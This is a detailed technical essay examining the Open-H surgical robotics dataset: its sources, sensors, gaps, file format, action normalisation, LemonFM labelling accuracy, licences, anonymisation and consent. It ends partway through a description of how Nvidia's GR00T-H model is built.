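The dVRK recordings are probably the most useful part of Open-H for studying how well skills transfer between laboratories. Ten groups contributed them, including Stanford, Turin, Óbuda University in Hungary and the University of California's Berkeley and San Diego campuses. Johns Hopkins provided just over half of the 95 hours. The groups used similar robots but different instruments, camera positions, lighting and materials. Researchers can therefore train a model on nine groups' recordings and test it on the tenth's, which no earlier surgical collection allowed.

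The BiTrack, MIRA and Maestro recordings are much too small and specialised for that kind of comparison. BiTrack appears only in operations on the bowel and womb, MIRA only in needle pick-up, and Maestro only in camera guidance. If a model did well on MIRA but badly on BiTrack, it would be hard to tell whether the difference came from the robot or the task.

### What the robots were doing

The paper sorts the recordings into 33 families of tasks, but four operations account for three quarters of the hours: gallbladder removal (172 hours), prostatectomy (169), hysterectomy (122) and hernia repair (119). Nelson and colleagues call all four "clinical workflows", and almost all the material on the last three does come from patients.

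Only about 79 of the 172 hours of gallbladder removal data come from patients. Another 69 are simulated, and about 23 use animal tissue ex vivo. The largest simulated part, 53 hours from Hong Kong Polytechnic University, repeats a single action in 11,520 episodes of about 17 seconds each. A simulated dVRK pulls tissue aside, as an assistant would, so that the surgeon can see. These hours make up almost two thirds of the simulated material in Open-H. They may help a model learn that action well, but they contain no complete gallbladder removal.

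The rest of the simulated gallbladder surgery comes from the Sano Centre for Computational Medicine in Poland, which recorded 6.7 hours by experts and about 9 by non-experts. Researchers can compare the two to study how skill affects what a model learns, although only in simulation.

Suturing and knot tying are better spread out, with 57 hours across 30 datasets from eight groups. Johns Hopkins supplied nearly half, and only about three hours are simulated. One Johns Hopkins dataset, which has 17 hours of benchtop wound closure, is almost three times the size of SutureBot. Around 13 of the 57 hours show suturing on real tissue, which matters because policies trained only on silicone have worked badly on tissue.

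Tissue handling, such as grasping, lifting and cutting away unwanted material, accounts for 19 hours of recordings across 18 datasets. Skills exercises, such as peg transfer, account for 25 hours across 14. These recordings are short in total but cover the separate movements that surgeons combine in an operation. They are also labelled with exactly what the operator was trying to do, unlike the Versius clips, which were divided by time.

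Flexible endoscopy accounts for 30 hours across eight datasets, all recorded on the benchtop. The largest part comes from the Texas colonoscope. At the Chinese University of Hong Kong, operators steered an endoscope to landmarks in a model stomach and followed artificial growths with the camera. A model can learn to navigate from these recordings, but the instruments look and move very differently from a surgical gripper.

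### Kinematics, cameras and other sensors

The inventory lists 12 of the 119 datasets as released without ground-truth kinematics (movements measured by the robot itself), eight from the University of British Columbia and four from the University of Tennessee. This contradicts Nelson and colleagues' statement that every dataset pairs video with kinematics.

The 12 datasets total less than five hours, so leaving them out would hardly change the overall figure. However, they include every Open-H recording from the commercial da Vinci Si and Xi. Open-H therefore has no measured movements from any commercial da Vinci, only from the dVRK. One of the Tennessee datasets appears from its name to include instrument tip positions, but the inventory does not list these as ground truth.

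The sensor figures are similarly generous. Nelson and colleagues report that 61% of the datasets have at least two camera views and that 44% have stereo video, which uses two side-by-side lenses to give a sense of depth. As shares of total hours, these figures would be much lower, because the largest datasets have the fewest sensors. All the Versius recordings, for example, have a single endoscope view.

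| Type of recording | Number of datasets | Share of datasets | Approximate share of hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two camera views | 72 | 61% | 20% |
| Stereo endoscope | 52 | 44% | 13% |
| Camera near the instrument or probe | 32 | 27% | 11% |
| Depth measurements | 28 | 24% | 5% |
| Ultrasound | 22 | 18% | 7% |
| Operator's gaze | 5 | 4% | under 1% |
| Force | 1 | 1% | under 1% |

Kinematic data provides some of the information missing from a single camera view, but not the distance between the instrument and the tissue. A model that depends on stereo video or on cameras near the instruments would have about 100 hours of training data, mostly from the dVRK.

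Five of the British Columbia datasets include a less common measurement: where the operator was looking, recorded 120 times a second. Since gaze often reaches a target before the hand does, a model might use it to work out what the operator intended. The simulated recordings include information that nobody can measure directly in a patient, such as the exact outline of each instrument and the angle of every visible surface. Developers can use this information to train software that recognises instruments or estimates depth, then test it on real video.

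### Whether Open-H is the largest dataset of its kind

The organisers' announcement, reproduced by GamesBeat, calls Open-H the world's largest healthcare robotics dataset, while CMR calls it the largest *open* one. The paper describes it more narrowly as the largest open dataset of medical robot video with synchronised kinematics.

The claim depends on kinematics, because LEMON, a collection of endoscopic surgery videos without movement data, has 938 hours, about a fifth more than Open-H. Nelson and colleagues used a model trained on LEMON to label many of the Versius recordings. LEMON is not primarily a robotics dataset, so it does not strictly disprove broader versions of the claim. But that distinction matters little to anyone training a model to recognise instruments, organs or stages of an operation, and LEMON offers them more video.

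Recorded movements are much more useful than video alone for training a policy, so it makes sense to compare Open-H with other surgical datasets that include kinematics. Open-H is by far the largest of those the paper compares. This ranking applies only to open datasets, and robot makers may hold much larger private collections that nobody outside the companies can measure.

The announcement's figure of more than 700 hours of surgical video is harder to defend. Of the full 780 hours, about 696 remain without ultrasound and flexible endoscopy. About 76 of those are simulated, which leaves about 620 hours of surgery with physical instruments. The paper's term, "medical robotic video", describes the full dataset better.

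### What is scarce

The clearest gap in Open-H is its shortage of failed attempts. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset consists mostly of successful demonstrations, and they cite earlier work in which failures were critical for training surgical world models. A world model has to predict what happens when a gripper misses a needle as well as when it grasps one. If it is trained almost entirely on successful grasps, it may show the needle rising with the gripper in both cases. A policy also needs examples of how to recover after something goes wrong.

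Only two datasets are explicitly labelled as failures. The University of California San Diego contributed 299 failed attempts to pull tissue aside, totalling 37 minutes, and the Sano Centre contributed about ten minutes of failures in simulation. Together they make up 0.1% of Open-H. Sano also supplied 126 simulated recoveries, totalling 11 minutes.

Open-H probably contains more failures than these labels suggest. Surgeons sometimes miss a grasp or drop a needle, and 489 hours of operations must include many such moments. Finding them would require watching the video or building software to detect them. SutureBot could be another source of failures, since 454 of its original demonstrations begin with one. But Open-H has 438 fewer SutureBot recordings than the original dataset, and it is unclear how many of those 454 recovery demonstrations remain.

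Force readings are almost as rare. Nvidia's page for GR00T-H lists force and torque among the kinds of data in Open-H, but the paper identifies only one dataset with force measurements. It comes from the Technical University of Munich and has about six hours of a robot arm pressing an ultrasound probe against a physical model. Open-H has no measurements of how hard a surgical instrument pulled or squeezed tissue. A model trained on it has to estimate force from how tissue stretches and changes colour, or work without it.

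The recordings from living animals total 2 hours and 40 minutes. TU Dresden's recordings show a general-purpose arm guiding an endoscope or holding tissue aside. The University of Science and Technology of China and Tuodao recorded 28 minutes of liver surgery with the Torin, and the Chinese University of Hong Kong recorded 22 minutes of ultrasound from inside the body. Living tissue bleeds and moves with every breath, unlike tissue on a bench. The recordings of operations on patients also show bleeding and breathing, but mostly with the Versius. Open-H has almost no recordings from a living body for the dVRK, which many laboratories use to test new policies.

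Neither the paper nor the dataset's Hugging Face page mentions any record of how patients fared, so users cannot tell which operations led to complications, how much blood a patient lost or whether a hernia came back. Imitation learning treats each recorded movement as an example to follow, so a movement that injured a patient counts as much as one that helped. This hardly matters for picking up a needle, where success is visible within seconds, but the results of choosing where to cut or how close to work to a nerve may not appear until weeks after the recording ends.

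## How recordings from twenty robots were made usable together

Most of the groups behind Open-H had built their own equipment to record from medical robots, which created two obstacles, according to Nelson and colleagues. Each group stored its data in its own format, so a user would have had to study dozens of formats before training a model. Each machine also had quirks that a user could not discover from the data alone.

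### How a clutch pedal can spoil a recording

Because the clutch pedal lets surgeons recentre their hands while the instruments stay still, the hands and the instruments can follow different paths. Suppose a console shrinks hand movements to a third of their size, and the surgeon wants to move an instrument 40 millimetres to the right. The surgeon's hand moves 60 millimetres right, 60 back with the pedal down, and 60 right again. The instrument moves 20 millimetres right, stops, and moves another 20. If the file contains only the hand movements, the instrument appears to go right, left and right again, ending 20 millimetres from where it started. In the middle stretch, the images show a motionless instrument while the kinematics show a command to move left. A policy trained on many such stretches may pull the instrument back halfway through a movement.

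Recording the instrument's own position removes the false movement but leaves a pause with no visible cause, so the policy may learn to stop at random. The training software Nvidia released for GR00T-H includes "clutch-aware filtering" and a correction for the scaling of hand movements. Such software needs information about when the pedal was down, or at least about how the clutch affected the recorded numbers.

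Nelson and colleagues give two other examples of hidden quirks. A surgeon may be controlling only some of the instruments in view, so an instrument can move without a matching command. The recording also may not show whether the operator was an expert surgeon or a machine-learning researcher.

### One file format

The organisers converted every dataset to version 2.1 of the LeRobot format, from an open-source library for robot learning. The format stores each episode's video as an MP4 file and the kinematics in Parquet files, which store tables column by column so that a program can read only the columns it needs. A separate index links each row of the table to the matching video.

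Nelson and colleagues say that this takes up to 98% less space than RLDS or HDF5, two other formats for robot data. Most of the saving comes from the video, because MP4 compression discards some detail. The original release of *SurgSync* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a dVRK collection that Open-H includes in part, keeps every pixel exactly and takes up about 100 gigabytes per hour, compared with about 6 for Open-H. Compression accounts for only part of the difference, because SurgSync has up to three high-definition views and most of Open-H's hours have one. The lost detail probably matters little for following an instrument, but it could matter for something as thin as a suture thread.

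Standard LeRobot files have fields for video, kinematics and a written instruction, but not for ultrasound settings, the stage of an operation or the instruments the surgeon is controlling. The organisers' guide for contributors explains how to add such fields so that ordinary LeRobot software can still read the files. *Releasing physical AI data & models with LeRobot and Hugging Face*, a guide for data publishers by Palma, Bartnik and van Strien (2026), uses LeRobot's newer version 3, so people with newer tools may have to convert Open-H first.

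The shared format makes every file readable, but the numbers in the files still have different meanings. The documentation for *Cosmos-3-H-Surgical-Simulator-alpha* (von Csefalvay, 2026), an outside developer's world model trained on Open-H, lists several layouts for the movements of a two-armed robot:

- 14 numbers, with a jaw opening, a position and three angles for each instrument.
- 14 numbers that are all joint readings.
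- 16 numbers, with a position, a four-number orientation and a jaw opening for each instrument.
- 23 numbers, which add the position and orientation of the endoscope.
- 20 numbers that already describe relative movement.

The first two layouts are the same length, so a program that checked only the number of columns would accept either one. Von Csefalvay left out the joint readings and every layout the software did not recognise, reasoning that plausible numbers with the wrong meaning do more harm than missing data.

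### A README for every dataset

Each dataset in Open-H comes with a README, a short document that follows a common template. Contributors state which robot they used, how they collected the data, how skilled the operators were and how they synchronised the video with the kinematics. They also describe what they varied, such as the lighting or camera position, and how the file represents movement, for example as joint angles or as the position of the instrument tip measured from the robot's base.

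SurgSync represents orientations as quaternions, which describe a rotation with four numbers. Its documentation specifies the order x, y, z, w, which matters because other software puts w first. In SurgSync's order, (0, 0, 0, 1) means no rotation, but a program that reads w first would treat it as a half turn and report no error.

Zhou and colleagues report that the cameras and arms recorded at rates from 30 to about 100 times a second, so the team matched everything to the clock of the left endoscope camera and kept ten samples per second. If the video lagged by a tenth of a second, an instrument moving at 50 millimetres a second would appear 5 millimetres from its recorded position.

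Few users would think to check for some of the listed problems. Of the 205 episodes, 96 record the commanded joint angles but not the commanded position of the instrument tips. In 41 episodes, some labels for the stage of the task come from a different task's list. Experts performed 74 of the episodes, and novices 37.

Users still have to correct for any problem a README describes, and the README can be wrong. An early version of the page for Nvidia's GR00T-H described the model's movements as absolute positions, while Nvidia's later version calls them relative, which agrees with the paper. A developer who trusted the early version could have mistaken an instruction to move 10 millimetres forward for one to go to a point 10 millimetres from the robot's base.

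### A common description of movement

Before training, Nvidia's software converts the movements in each dataset to a common form that describes how the instrument tip should move relative to its current position. The software has a separate configuration for each of 16 embodiments. If the model worked with joint angles instead, it would have to learn how each robot's joints determine the position of its instruments. Using relative movement also makes the robot's location less important. If a stretched cable makes every position reading wrong by the same 5 millimetres, the error disappears when the software subtracts one position from another.

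Nvidia based GR00T-H on GR00T N1.6, a general model that also uses relative movements for most robots. Nvidia reports that this makes the model's motion smoother and more accurate.

**Relative position and rotation.** Let p_t be the position of the instrument tip at time *t*, measured from the robot's base. Let R_t be its orientation, written as a 3 × 3 rotation matrix. The three columns of the matrix are the directions of the instrument's own axes. For a target *k* steps later, the relative movement is:

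Δp = R_tᵀ (p_{t+k} − p_t)

ΔR = R_tᵀ R_{t+k}

The subtraction removes the starting position. Multiplying by R_tᵀ, the transpose of R_t, then converts the result from the base's axes to the instrument's axes.

Suppose robots A and B make the same movement, in which the instrument advances 10 millimetres along its own first axis and turns 30 degrees about its third. Their bases face different ways, so the instrument starts at 0 degrees in A's coordinates and 90 degrees in B's.

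| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Current position (mm) | (100, 50, 0) | (20, 200, 80) |
| Target position (mm) | (110, 50, 0) | (20, 210, 80) |
| Current and target angle | 0°, 30° | 90°, 120° |
| Difference in position, base's axes | (10, 0, 0) | (0, 10, 0) |
| Δp, instrument's axes | (10, 0, 0) | (10, 0, 0) |
| Relative rotation | 30° | 30° |

For robot A, R_t is the identity matrix, which leaves the difference in position unchanged. For robot B, the rows of R_tᵀ are (0, 1, 0), (−1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Multiplying this matrix by (0, 10, 0) gives (10, 0, 0), so the two robots now have identical training examples.

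The subtraction alone would not have been enough, as the fourth row of the table shows. O'Neill and colleagues left this problem unsolved in Open X-Embodiment, where the same numbers could mean different motions on two robots. Von Csefalvay uses the formula above. Nelson and colleagues do not specify which axes they use for relative position, but they call the Cosmos-H simulator's version "hybrid-relative", which may mean that position and rotation use different axes. If GR00T-H measures position along fixed axes, the two robots in the example would match in rotation but not in position, unless someone had aligned their axes first.

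Even the full formula works only if both robots use the same axes for the instrument. If the jaws point along the first axis on one robot and the third on the other, the two robots' numbers will still differ.

Nelson and colleagues have the policy output each rotation as six numbers instead of three angles, because angles can jump in value when the rotation barely changes. Turns of 179 and −179 degrees are only 2 degrees apart, but a model that compares the numbers would treat them as 358 degrees apart. The six-number form, which comes from *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* (2019), changes smoothly as the rotation does.

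The six numbers are the first two columns of ΔR. For the 30-degree turn above, they are (0.87, 0.50, 0) and (−0.50, 0.87, 0). The third column adds no information because it is always perpendicular to the other two.

A model's output will rarely be an exact rotation, since the two columns must have length 1 and meet at a right angle. If the model outputs the columns a₁ and a₂, software can restore a proper rotation in three steps:

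b₁ = a₁ / ‖a₁‖

b₂ = (a₂ − (b₁·a₂) b₁) / ‖a₂ − (b₁·a₂) b₁‖

b₃ = b₁ × b₂

The first step scales a₁ to length 1. The second removes the part of a₂ that points along b₁ and scales the rest to length 1. The third calculates the missing column. Each instrument needs ten numbers: three for position, six for rotation and one for the jaw.

This form is easy to get wrong. For an instrument that does not turn, the two columns are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Von Csefalvay's sample file instead has (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0), which is not a valid rotation and would make the second step above divide by zero.

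**Scaling.** Positions in millimetres and parts of a rotation matrix have very different sizes, and without scaling the larger numbers would dominate training. The software therefore subtracts the mean μ from each number and divides by the standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the values spread. It then limits the result to between −5 and 5:

z = clip((a − μ) / σ, −5, 5)

Like ACT, GR00T-H predicts a chunk of future movements at once, and the software calculates a separate μ and σ for each step in the chunk. An instrument might typically move 0.5 millimetres by the first step and 15 by the last. Dividing by a shared σ of 15 would shrink a first step of 0.5 millimetres to 0.03, and the model would learn little about the instrument's next movement. Giving the first step its own σ of 0.5 scales that movement to 1 instead.

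The limits protect against faulty readings. If a tracking error made the instrument appear to jump 20 millimetres in the first step, the scaled value would be 40, and the software would cut it to 5, which corresponds to 2.5 millimetres. The software would also cut a real movement that large, but such movements should be very rare.

**Merging the statistics.** The same robot set-up often appears in several datasets, each with its own mean and spread. The software combines them with a method called weighted moment matching. If dataset *i* has mean μᵢ, standard deviation σᵢ and weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the standard formulas are:

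μ = Σ wᵢ μᵢ

σ² = Σ wᵢ (σᵢ² + (μᵢ − μ)²)

Each dataset's weight reflects how often the training program draws examples from it. Suppose the program takes three quarters of its examples from a dataset with a mean of 0 millimetres and a standard deviation of 2, and a quarter from one with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 4. The combined mean is 1. The combined variance is 0.75 × (4 + 1) + 0.25 × (16 + 9) = 10, so the standard deviation is about 3.2. A weighted average of the two standard deviations would give 2.5, because it leaves out the distance between the means.

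The software merges statistics only within one robot set-up, so a scaled value of 1 can mean 2 millimetres on one robot and 6 on another. GR00T-H has a separate output layer for each set-up to handle such differences, while the Cosmos-H simulator uses one 44-number format for all its robots.

Nelson and colleagues refined these choices through repeated tests on real and simulated robots, but they do not report how GR00T-H performs without each one. Relative movement and scaling are common in robot learning and probably help, though the paper does not show how much each contributes.

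### Why operations need labels

In a tabletop exercise such as peg transfer, one image usually shows what to do next. If the gripper holds a block and a peg is free, the block goes on the peg. In an operation, the next step also depends on earlier events, a property Nelson and colleagues call "non-Markovian". An image of an instrument resting against the gallbladder could come just before the surgeon cuts, places a clip or pulls the tissue aside to check something.

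This ambiguity can make a simple policy perform an action that no surgeon chose. Suppose half the surgeons move 10 millimetres left after nearly identical images, and half move 10 millimetres right. A policy trained to minimise its average squared error will predict the midpoint and stay still. More advanced policies can pick one of the two directions, but they still need information about what the surgeon was trying to do. Labels for the stage of the operation (the *phase*) and the smaller action under way (the *gesture*) provide some of that information.

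People labelled a small part of the Versius recordings by hand. Nelson and colleagues used these examples to fine-tune LemonFM, the model trained on LEMON's surgical videos, and then used it to label all the gallbladder removals and hysterectomies.

| Operation | Labelled by hand | Labelled by LemonFM | Accuracy of LemonFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernia repair | 32 minutes: outlines of instruments and anatomy, and actions | None | Not applicable |
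| Gallbladder removal | 500 minutes: phases and gestures | 80 hours | 0.65 for phases, 0.56 for gestures |
| Hysterectomy | 1,000 minutes: phases | 124 hours | 0.75 for phases |

The hernia labels are the most detailed. They mark about 9,600 images pixel by pixel, at five frames a second. That is enough to fine-tune or test software that finds instruments, but the images come from only 13 episodes, so they show little of the variation between patients. The other hernia repairs and the prostatectomies have no such labels.

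The automatic labels cover about 205 hours, but many of them are wrong. If the test accuracy holds for all the recordings, the phase is wrong for about 28 of the 80 hours of gallbladder removal and about 31 hours of hysterectomy, and the gesture is wrong for about 35 of the gallbladder hours. Both labels would then be right for at most 56% of the gallbladder video, or about 36% if the two kinds of error are unrelated.

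How much this matters depends on where the errors fall. If LemonFM mostly changes phase a few seconds too early or too late, the labels are still useful for most purposes. If it mistakes one phase for another over long stretches, a model trained on the labels could learn to connect an instruction with the wrong action. Nelson and colleagues report only overall accuracies, which do not distinguish between these cases or show how well LemonFM recognises rare phases. Adding more LemonFM labels is unlikely to average the errors out, because a model tends to make the same mistake on similar images.

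The labels are good enough for narrowing a search. Someone looking for a particular phase of a hysterectomy can start with the clips LemonFM labeled as that phase and check them by eye. Rare phases would take more checking. If a phase took up 5% of the video, and LemonFM correctly labeled 65% of it but also applied the label to 5% of everything else, only about 40% of the video with that label would show the phase.

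The automatic labels are poorly suited to testing another model. A perfect model would agree with the gallbladder phase labels only 65% of the time, and a worse one could score higher by repeating LemonFM's mistakes. The 1,500 minutes of hand-made phase labels are much better, as long as the test operations are not in the training data.

Users may be able to correct errors in the phase labels. Phases often last for minutes, so a label that changes for two seconds and then changes back is probably wrong. But the Versius recordings come in one-minute clips, so if LemonFM labelled an entire clip wrongly, there may be no surrounding video to correct it with.

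## What is open, and on what terms

People call a dataset or model "open" if anyone can download it, but the word can also mean that users may change and share it, sell products based on it, or repeat the work that produced it. Open-H and the three models discussed here are all free to download from Hugging Face, but their terms differ on what users may do with them.

### The licences

Open-H has a CC BY 4.0 licence, a standard licence from the non-profit Creative Commons. Users may copy, edit and redistribute the recordings and use them in commercial products, as long as they credit the source and say what they changed. They do not have to share their own data or models in return.

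| Release | Licence | Commercial use | Needed to repeat the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-H | CC BY 4.0 | Yes, with credit | Robots, operators and, for most of the hours, patients |
| GR00T-H (March 2026) | NVIDIA OneWay Noncommercial License | No | Open-H, public code and 32 A100 processors for a day and a half |
| GR00T-H-N1.7 (June 2026) | NVIDIA Open Model License | Yes, with conditions | Open-H and public code |
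| Cosmos-H simulator (March 2026) | NVIDIA Open Model License | Yes, with conditions | Open-H, public code and 64 A100 processors |

Nvidia released the first GR00T-H for research and development only. This limit probably came from the underlying model, GR00T N1.6. In April, Nvidia (2026) released that model's successor, GR00T N1.7, with a commercial licence, and GR00T-H-N1.7, which can also be used commercially, followed two months later. The recordings cannot be the reason for the limit, because their CC BY licence allows commercial use and Nvidia trained both versions of GR00T-H on them.

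The results published by Nelson and colleagues cover only the first GR00T-H, which companies cannot use commercially. The newer model may do as well or better, but a company would have to run its own tests to find out.

Nvidia's *GR00T-H-N1.7* page and *Cosmos-H-Surgical-Simulator* (2026) both specify the NVIDIA Open Model License. In the April 2025 text of that licence, Nvidia (2025) requires anyone who passes on a model to include the licence and a notice crediting Nvidia. Extra terms for "Cosmos models" apply even to people who only use such a model's output to train another AI model. Nvidia defines a Cosmos model as any multimodal model under the licence, so the extra terms probably cover the simulator and may cover GR00T-H-N1.7. A laboratory that trains a policy on real video from Open-H only has to credit the source, but if it adds artificial video from the simulator, it should check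 Nvidia's terms as well.

Releases with similar names can have different terms. The files for *Cosmos-H-Surgical*, a separate model that generates surgical video, include an older edition for non-commercial use only and a newer one that companies may use.

In its catalogue of medical models, Nvidia labels the simulator "Commercial" but limits it to engineering and research, and says it is not a medical device. A robot maker could therefore use the simulator while developing a product, but would still need its own evidence of safety and a regulator's approval before selling it to hospitals.

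### Repeating the work

Nelson and colleagues write that the public repositories contain everything needed to reproduce their results. This is largely true of the training, since they give the mixture of datasets and the main settings, and the code and starting models are public. The final training run for GR00T-H took about 1,150 processor-hours, which would cost perhaps a few thousand dollars to rent. Many university groups could afford that, although the total excludes earlier trial runs.

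The robot tests are much harder to repeat. They require a dVRK-Si, a Versius and a MIRA, and few laboratories have more than one of these. Even the same laboratory may get different results later. During the tests, instruments wore down, the team had to replace some cameras, and ACT did worse than in the original SutureBot experiments. The dataset inventory does not identify the recordings used to prepare GR00T-H for its test on pork belly, so it is unclear whether an outside group could prepare the model in the same way.

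Only the finished versions of the clinical recordings are public, so nobody outside the contributing organisations can repeat how they were prepared. Users cannot see what the contributors removed to protect patients or check how they decided what to remove.

### What CMR means by "anonymised"

CMR Surgical's announcement, reproduced by Surgical Robotics Technology, describes the company's recordings as anonymised but does not explain the method. The best guide to the company's thinking is its patent *Anonymising robotic data*, based on a 2019 British application. CMR has not said whether it used the patented method for Open-H.

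The patent starts from a common problem. An endoscope often records while a member of staff is holding it or attaching it to the robot, and it may film the patient's face, the staff, or a whiteboard with the patient's name. It can do so again whenever someone takes it out, for example to clean the lens. CMR describes two remedies, which can be combined:

- Software looks for faces and other identifying details, then deletes or blurs them.
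- Software keeps only the video recorded between the endoscope's entry into the body and its withdrawal, and discards the rest.

For the second remedy, the software has to detect when the endoscope enters and leaves the body. It can use the position of the robot's arm, a sensor on the instrument, or changes in the colour of the picture. It can also look for the opening of the tube into the body, which appears as a circle that grows or shrinks as the camera approaches or backs away.

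CMR considers video from inside the body "highly unlikely" to identify anyone, which is reasonable because few people could recognise a patient from their internal organs. But one clear frame of a face or a whiteboard could be enough to identify a patient, and even a low error rate could leave many frames from outside the body in a collection this large. The Versius operations in Open-H contain about 106 million frames. If the camera had been outside the body for 1% of the original video, and the software had missed one in a thousand of those frames, roughly 1,000 would remain, or about 18 seconds of video.

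Identifying details can remain even if the video is cut at the right moments. Some recording systems print the patient's name, the hospital or the date over the picture, and this text stays visible while the camera is inside the body. An exact date and time could also let someone match a recording to a hospital's schedule. LeRobot files normally avoid this problem by measuring time from the start of each episode, but a date could remain in a file name or an extra field.

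The kinematics may carry some risk too. CMR acknowledges in the patent that the placement and movement of a robot's arms could identify the patient or surgeon, especially when combined with video. Surgeons are probably more exposed than patients, because one surgeon may appear in dozens of operations and have a recognisable way of working. Someone with access to a hospital's original logs could search them for the same sequence of numbers.

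CMR's patent also uses "anonymised" more loosely than European data protection law does, since it counts encrypted video that an authorised person can later decrypt. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), information is anonymous only if nobody is reasonably likely to identify the person, so encrypted video would remain personal data for whoever held the key. Open-H's videos are not encrypted, but the example shows why the word "anonymised" alone is not enough to judge how well a recording protects a patient.

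Nvidia's *Privacy* page for the first GR00T-H is more categorical. Nvidia answers "No" to whether personal data went into the model, "None" to whether anyone could extract personal data from it, and "Yes" to whether the training data complies with any requests for correction or removal. That last answer may mean only that nobody has made a request. Removing a patient's clips would in practice require a record of which clips show that patient, and the recordings might still count as personal data for the organisation that held such a record.

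### Consent and ethics approval

Nelson and colleagues do not name an ethics board that approved the clinical recordings or say what the patients agreed to. The main Hugging Face page for Open-H does not mention consent or anonymisation, though the README for each dataset may contain more detail. Nvidia leaves it to developers to make sure the dataset meets their industry's requirements.

CMR has published two documents that show how it handles patient data, but neither explains the basis for Open-H. One is a leaflet and consent form for its clinical registry, which tracks how patients fare after Versius operations. CMR Surgical (2019) tells patients that taking part is voluntary and that hospitals will send details such as age, diagnosis and complications under a code number. Only approved partners may use the data, after a committee has reviewed their plans. Patients can withdraw, but CMR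 keeps the information it already has, relying on a GDPR exemption for scientific research.

The leaflet does not mention video. Its promise to share information only with approved partners would also be hard to reconcile with a public download, so the release of the Versius recordings must depend on some other permission or on the argument that they are anonymous. The registry's entry on ISRCTN, a public list of clinical studies, likewise concerns outcomes and the safety monitoring legally required of device makers.

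The other document, CMR Surgical's *U.S. Privacy Notice* (2025), lists research and product development among the company's reasons for using personal information. It does not mention surgical video or public datasets, and it applies only to US residents. Most patients in Open-H probably lived elsewhere, since surgeons in other countries had used the Versius for years before American regulators authorised it in 2024.

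None of this is evidence that CMR acted improperly. Hospitals often ask patients for permission to record operations and reuse the video, and CMR may have relied on such agreements or decided that it didn't need consent to publish. In the patent, CMR argues that privacy restrictions would no longer apply once data were anonymous, and the GDPR does exclude anonymous information. But a patient who agreed to a recording for teaching might still object to its being released publicly. CMR and Nvidia could answer much of this concern by publishing the wording of the consent forms, the countries involved and the name of whoever checked the anonymisation.

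The same information is missing for the smaller clinical contributions. This matters especially for Rob Surgical's recordings, which run about an hour and a half each. The surgical team would normally take the camera out to clean it several times in an operation that long, so someone should have cut or covered that footage.

### Arguments for and against releasing the recordings

The best argument for releasing the data is that small laboratories could not record real operations themselves. Now even a group without a surgical robot can train a model. In *Cosmos-3-ac-Surgical*, von Csefalvay (2026) presents a surgical world model independent of Nvidia's project and asks its users to cite Open-H.

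Hugging Face showed 61,457 downloads of Open-H in one month, which suggests wide interest. Most of these must have been partial or automated, because the dataset is 4.5 terabytes and that many full downloads would total about 277,000 terabytes.

Because the files are public, outsiders can also check the organisers' claims about the dataset's size and quality.

The most serious objection is that nobody can take the recordings back. The CC BY licence is irrevocable for users who follow its terms, though it does not override patients' privacy rights. If an identifiable face turned up, Nvidia could delete the clip from its own page, which has a link for reporting problems, but not from every copy. Claru, a data vendor, already lists a copy of Open-H under another user's account. Models trained on the clip would also remain in circulation.

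The organisers could compromise by publishing the benchtop, animal and simulated recordings openly and requiring researchers to apply for the clinical ones, as CMR already does for its registry. They would then have a record of users and could ask them to delete a faulty file, though they could not force a dishonest user to comply. But researchers would have to apply for most of Open-H's hours, which a large company with a legal department could do more easily than a small laboratory. The case for restricting access would be much weaker if CMR showed that an independent group had checked the video.

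A second objection is that the contributors chose what to release. In Hospital Management, CMR's co-founder Mark Slack refers to thousands of cases in the company's registry, as well as its surgical videos and robot data. The Versius recordings in Open-H may come from only a few hundred operations, and CMR has not explained how it chose them. If it left out difficult operations, the training data would include too few emergencies, and users could not measure the gap. But companies would probably have contributed nothing if they had not controlled the selection. A model can still learn how instruments move from a favourable selection, but such a selection is a poor basis for estimating how often operations go wrong.

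The largest archives may remain closed. Surgeons performed about 2.7 million operations with Intuitive's da Vinci robots in 2024. If Intuitive kept one hour of video and kinematics from one operation in a thousand, it would gain 2,700 hours a year, more than three times the size of Open-H. Outsiders do not know how much it keeps. Intuitive can train its own models on the Versius recordings without sharing any of its own data.

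A "share-alike" licence would have required anyone who published an edited version of Open-H to release it on the same terms. That would have done little to open the private archives. A company could keep its edited version to itself, and it is legally unclear whether a model trained on the data would count as one.

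## How GR00T-H was built

GR00T-H began as GR00T N1.6, a general robot model that Nvidia released in December 2025, mainly for humanoid robots. The model has about three billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Nvidia's *GR00T N1.6* (2025) describes several thousand hours of new training recordings from two-armed robots, humanoids and a simulated household robot, none of them surgical. Nvidia and its partners then trained the whole model further on Open-H.

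Nelson and colleagues chose GR00T N1.6 because it had already learned to handle many kinds of objects and could accept images of different shapes and sizes. It also has a separate output layer for each robot, which suits a dataset whose robots move and report movement so differently.

### From a camera image to 50 movements

Suppose a dVRK has to pick up a suture needle. GR00T-H receives an image from the endoscope, one from each of the two small cameras on the instruments, and the instruction "pick up the needle". A vision network divides each image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The model joins the lists from all the cameras and adds the words of the instruction, also converted to numbers. A vision-language network with about two billion parameters combines them into a numerical description of the scene and the task.

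The row can be any length, so the same model can run on a Versius with one camera view and a dVRK with three. Nvidia standardised the cameras to one main view plus optional extra views, such as those from cameras on the instruments. GR00T-H therefore uses only one of the two images from a stereo endoscope and loses the direct depth information that the pair would give.

The training software also shrinks every image to 392 × 224 pixels, about one twenty-fourth the pixel count of a standard high-definition frame. A suture thread five pixels wide in a high-definition frame would be about one pixel wide after shrinking. The smaller image has enough detail to find a gripper, but thread may be hard to follow.

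GR00T-H has no record of earlier images, so the instruction has to specify the current step of the task. A person or another program has to change the instruction when that step is finished.

A second network, the *diffusion transformer*, plans the movements. Diffusion is best known from image generators, which start with random noise and refine it into a picture. GR00T-H similarly starts with random numbers and refines them into a plan of movements, 50 steps at a time. Each step takes 20 numbers for a two-armed robot, so a plan has 1,000. At 30 steps a second, the rate in SutureBot, the plan covers about 1.7 seconds.

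GR00T-H uses a form of diffusion called *flow matching*. During training, the software takes a recorded sequence of movements *a* and an equally long list of random numbers ε, and blends them:

x_τ = (1 − τ) ε + τ a

The value τ runs from 0, which gives pure noise, to 1, which gives the recorded movements. The model receives the blend, the value of τ and the description of the scene, *o*. It has to output the direction from the noise to the recorded movements, called the *velocity*. Training reduces the squared error:

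‖v(x_τ, τ, o) − (a − ε)‖²

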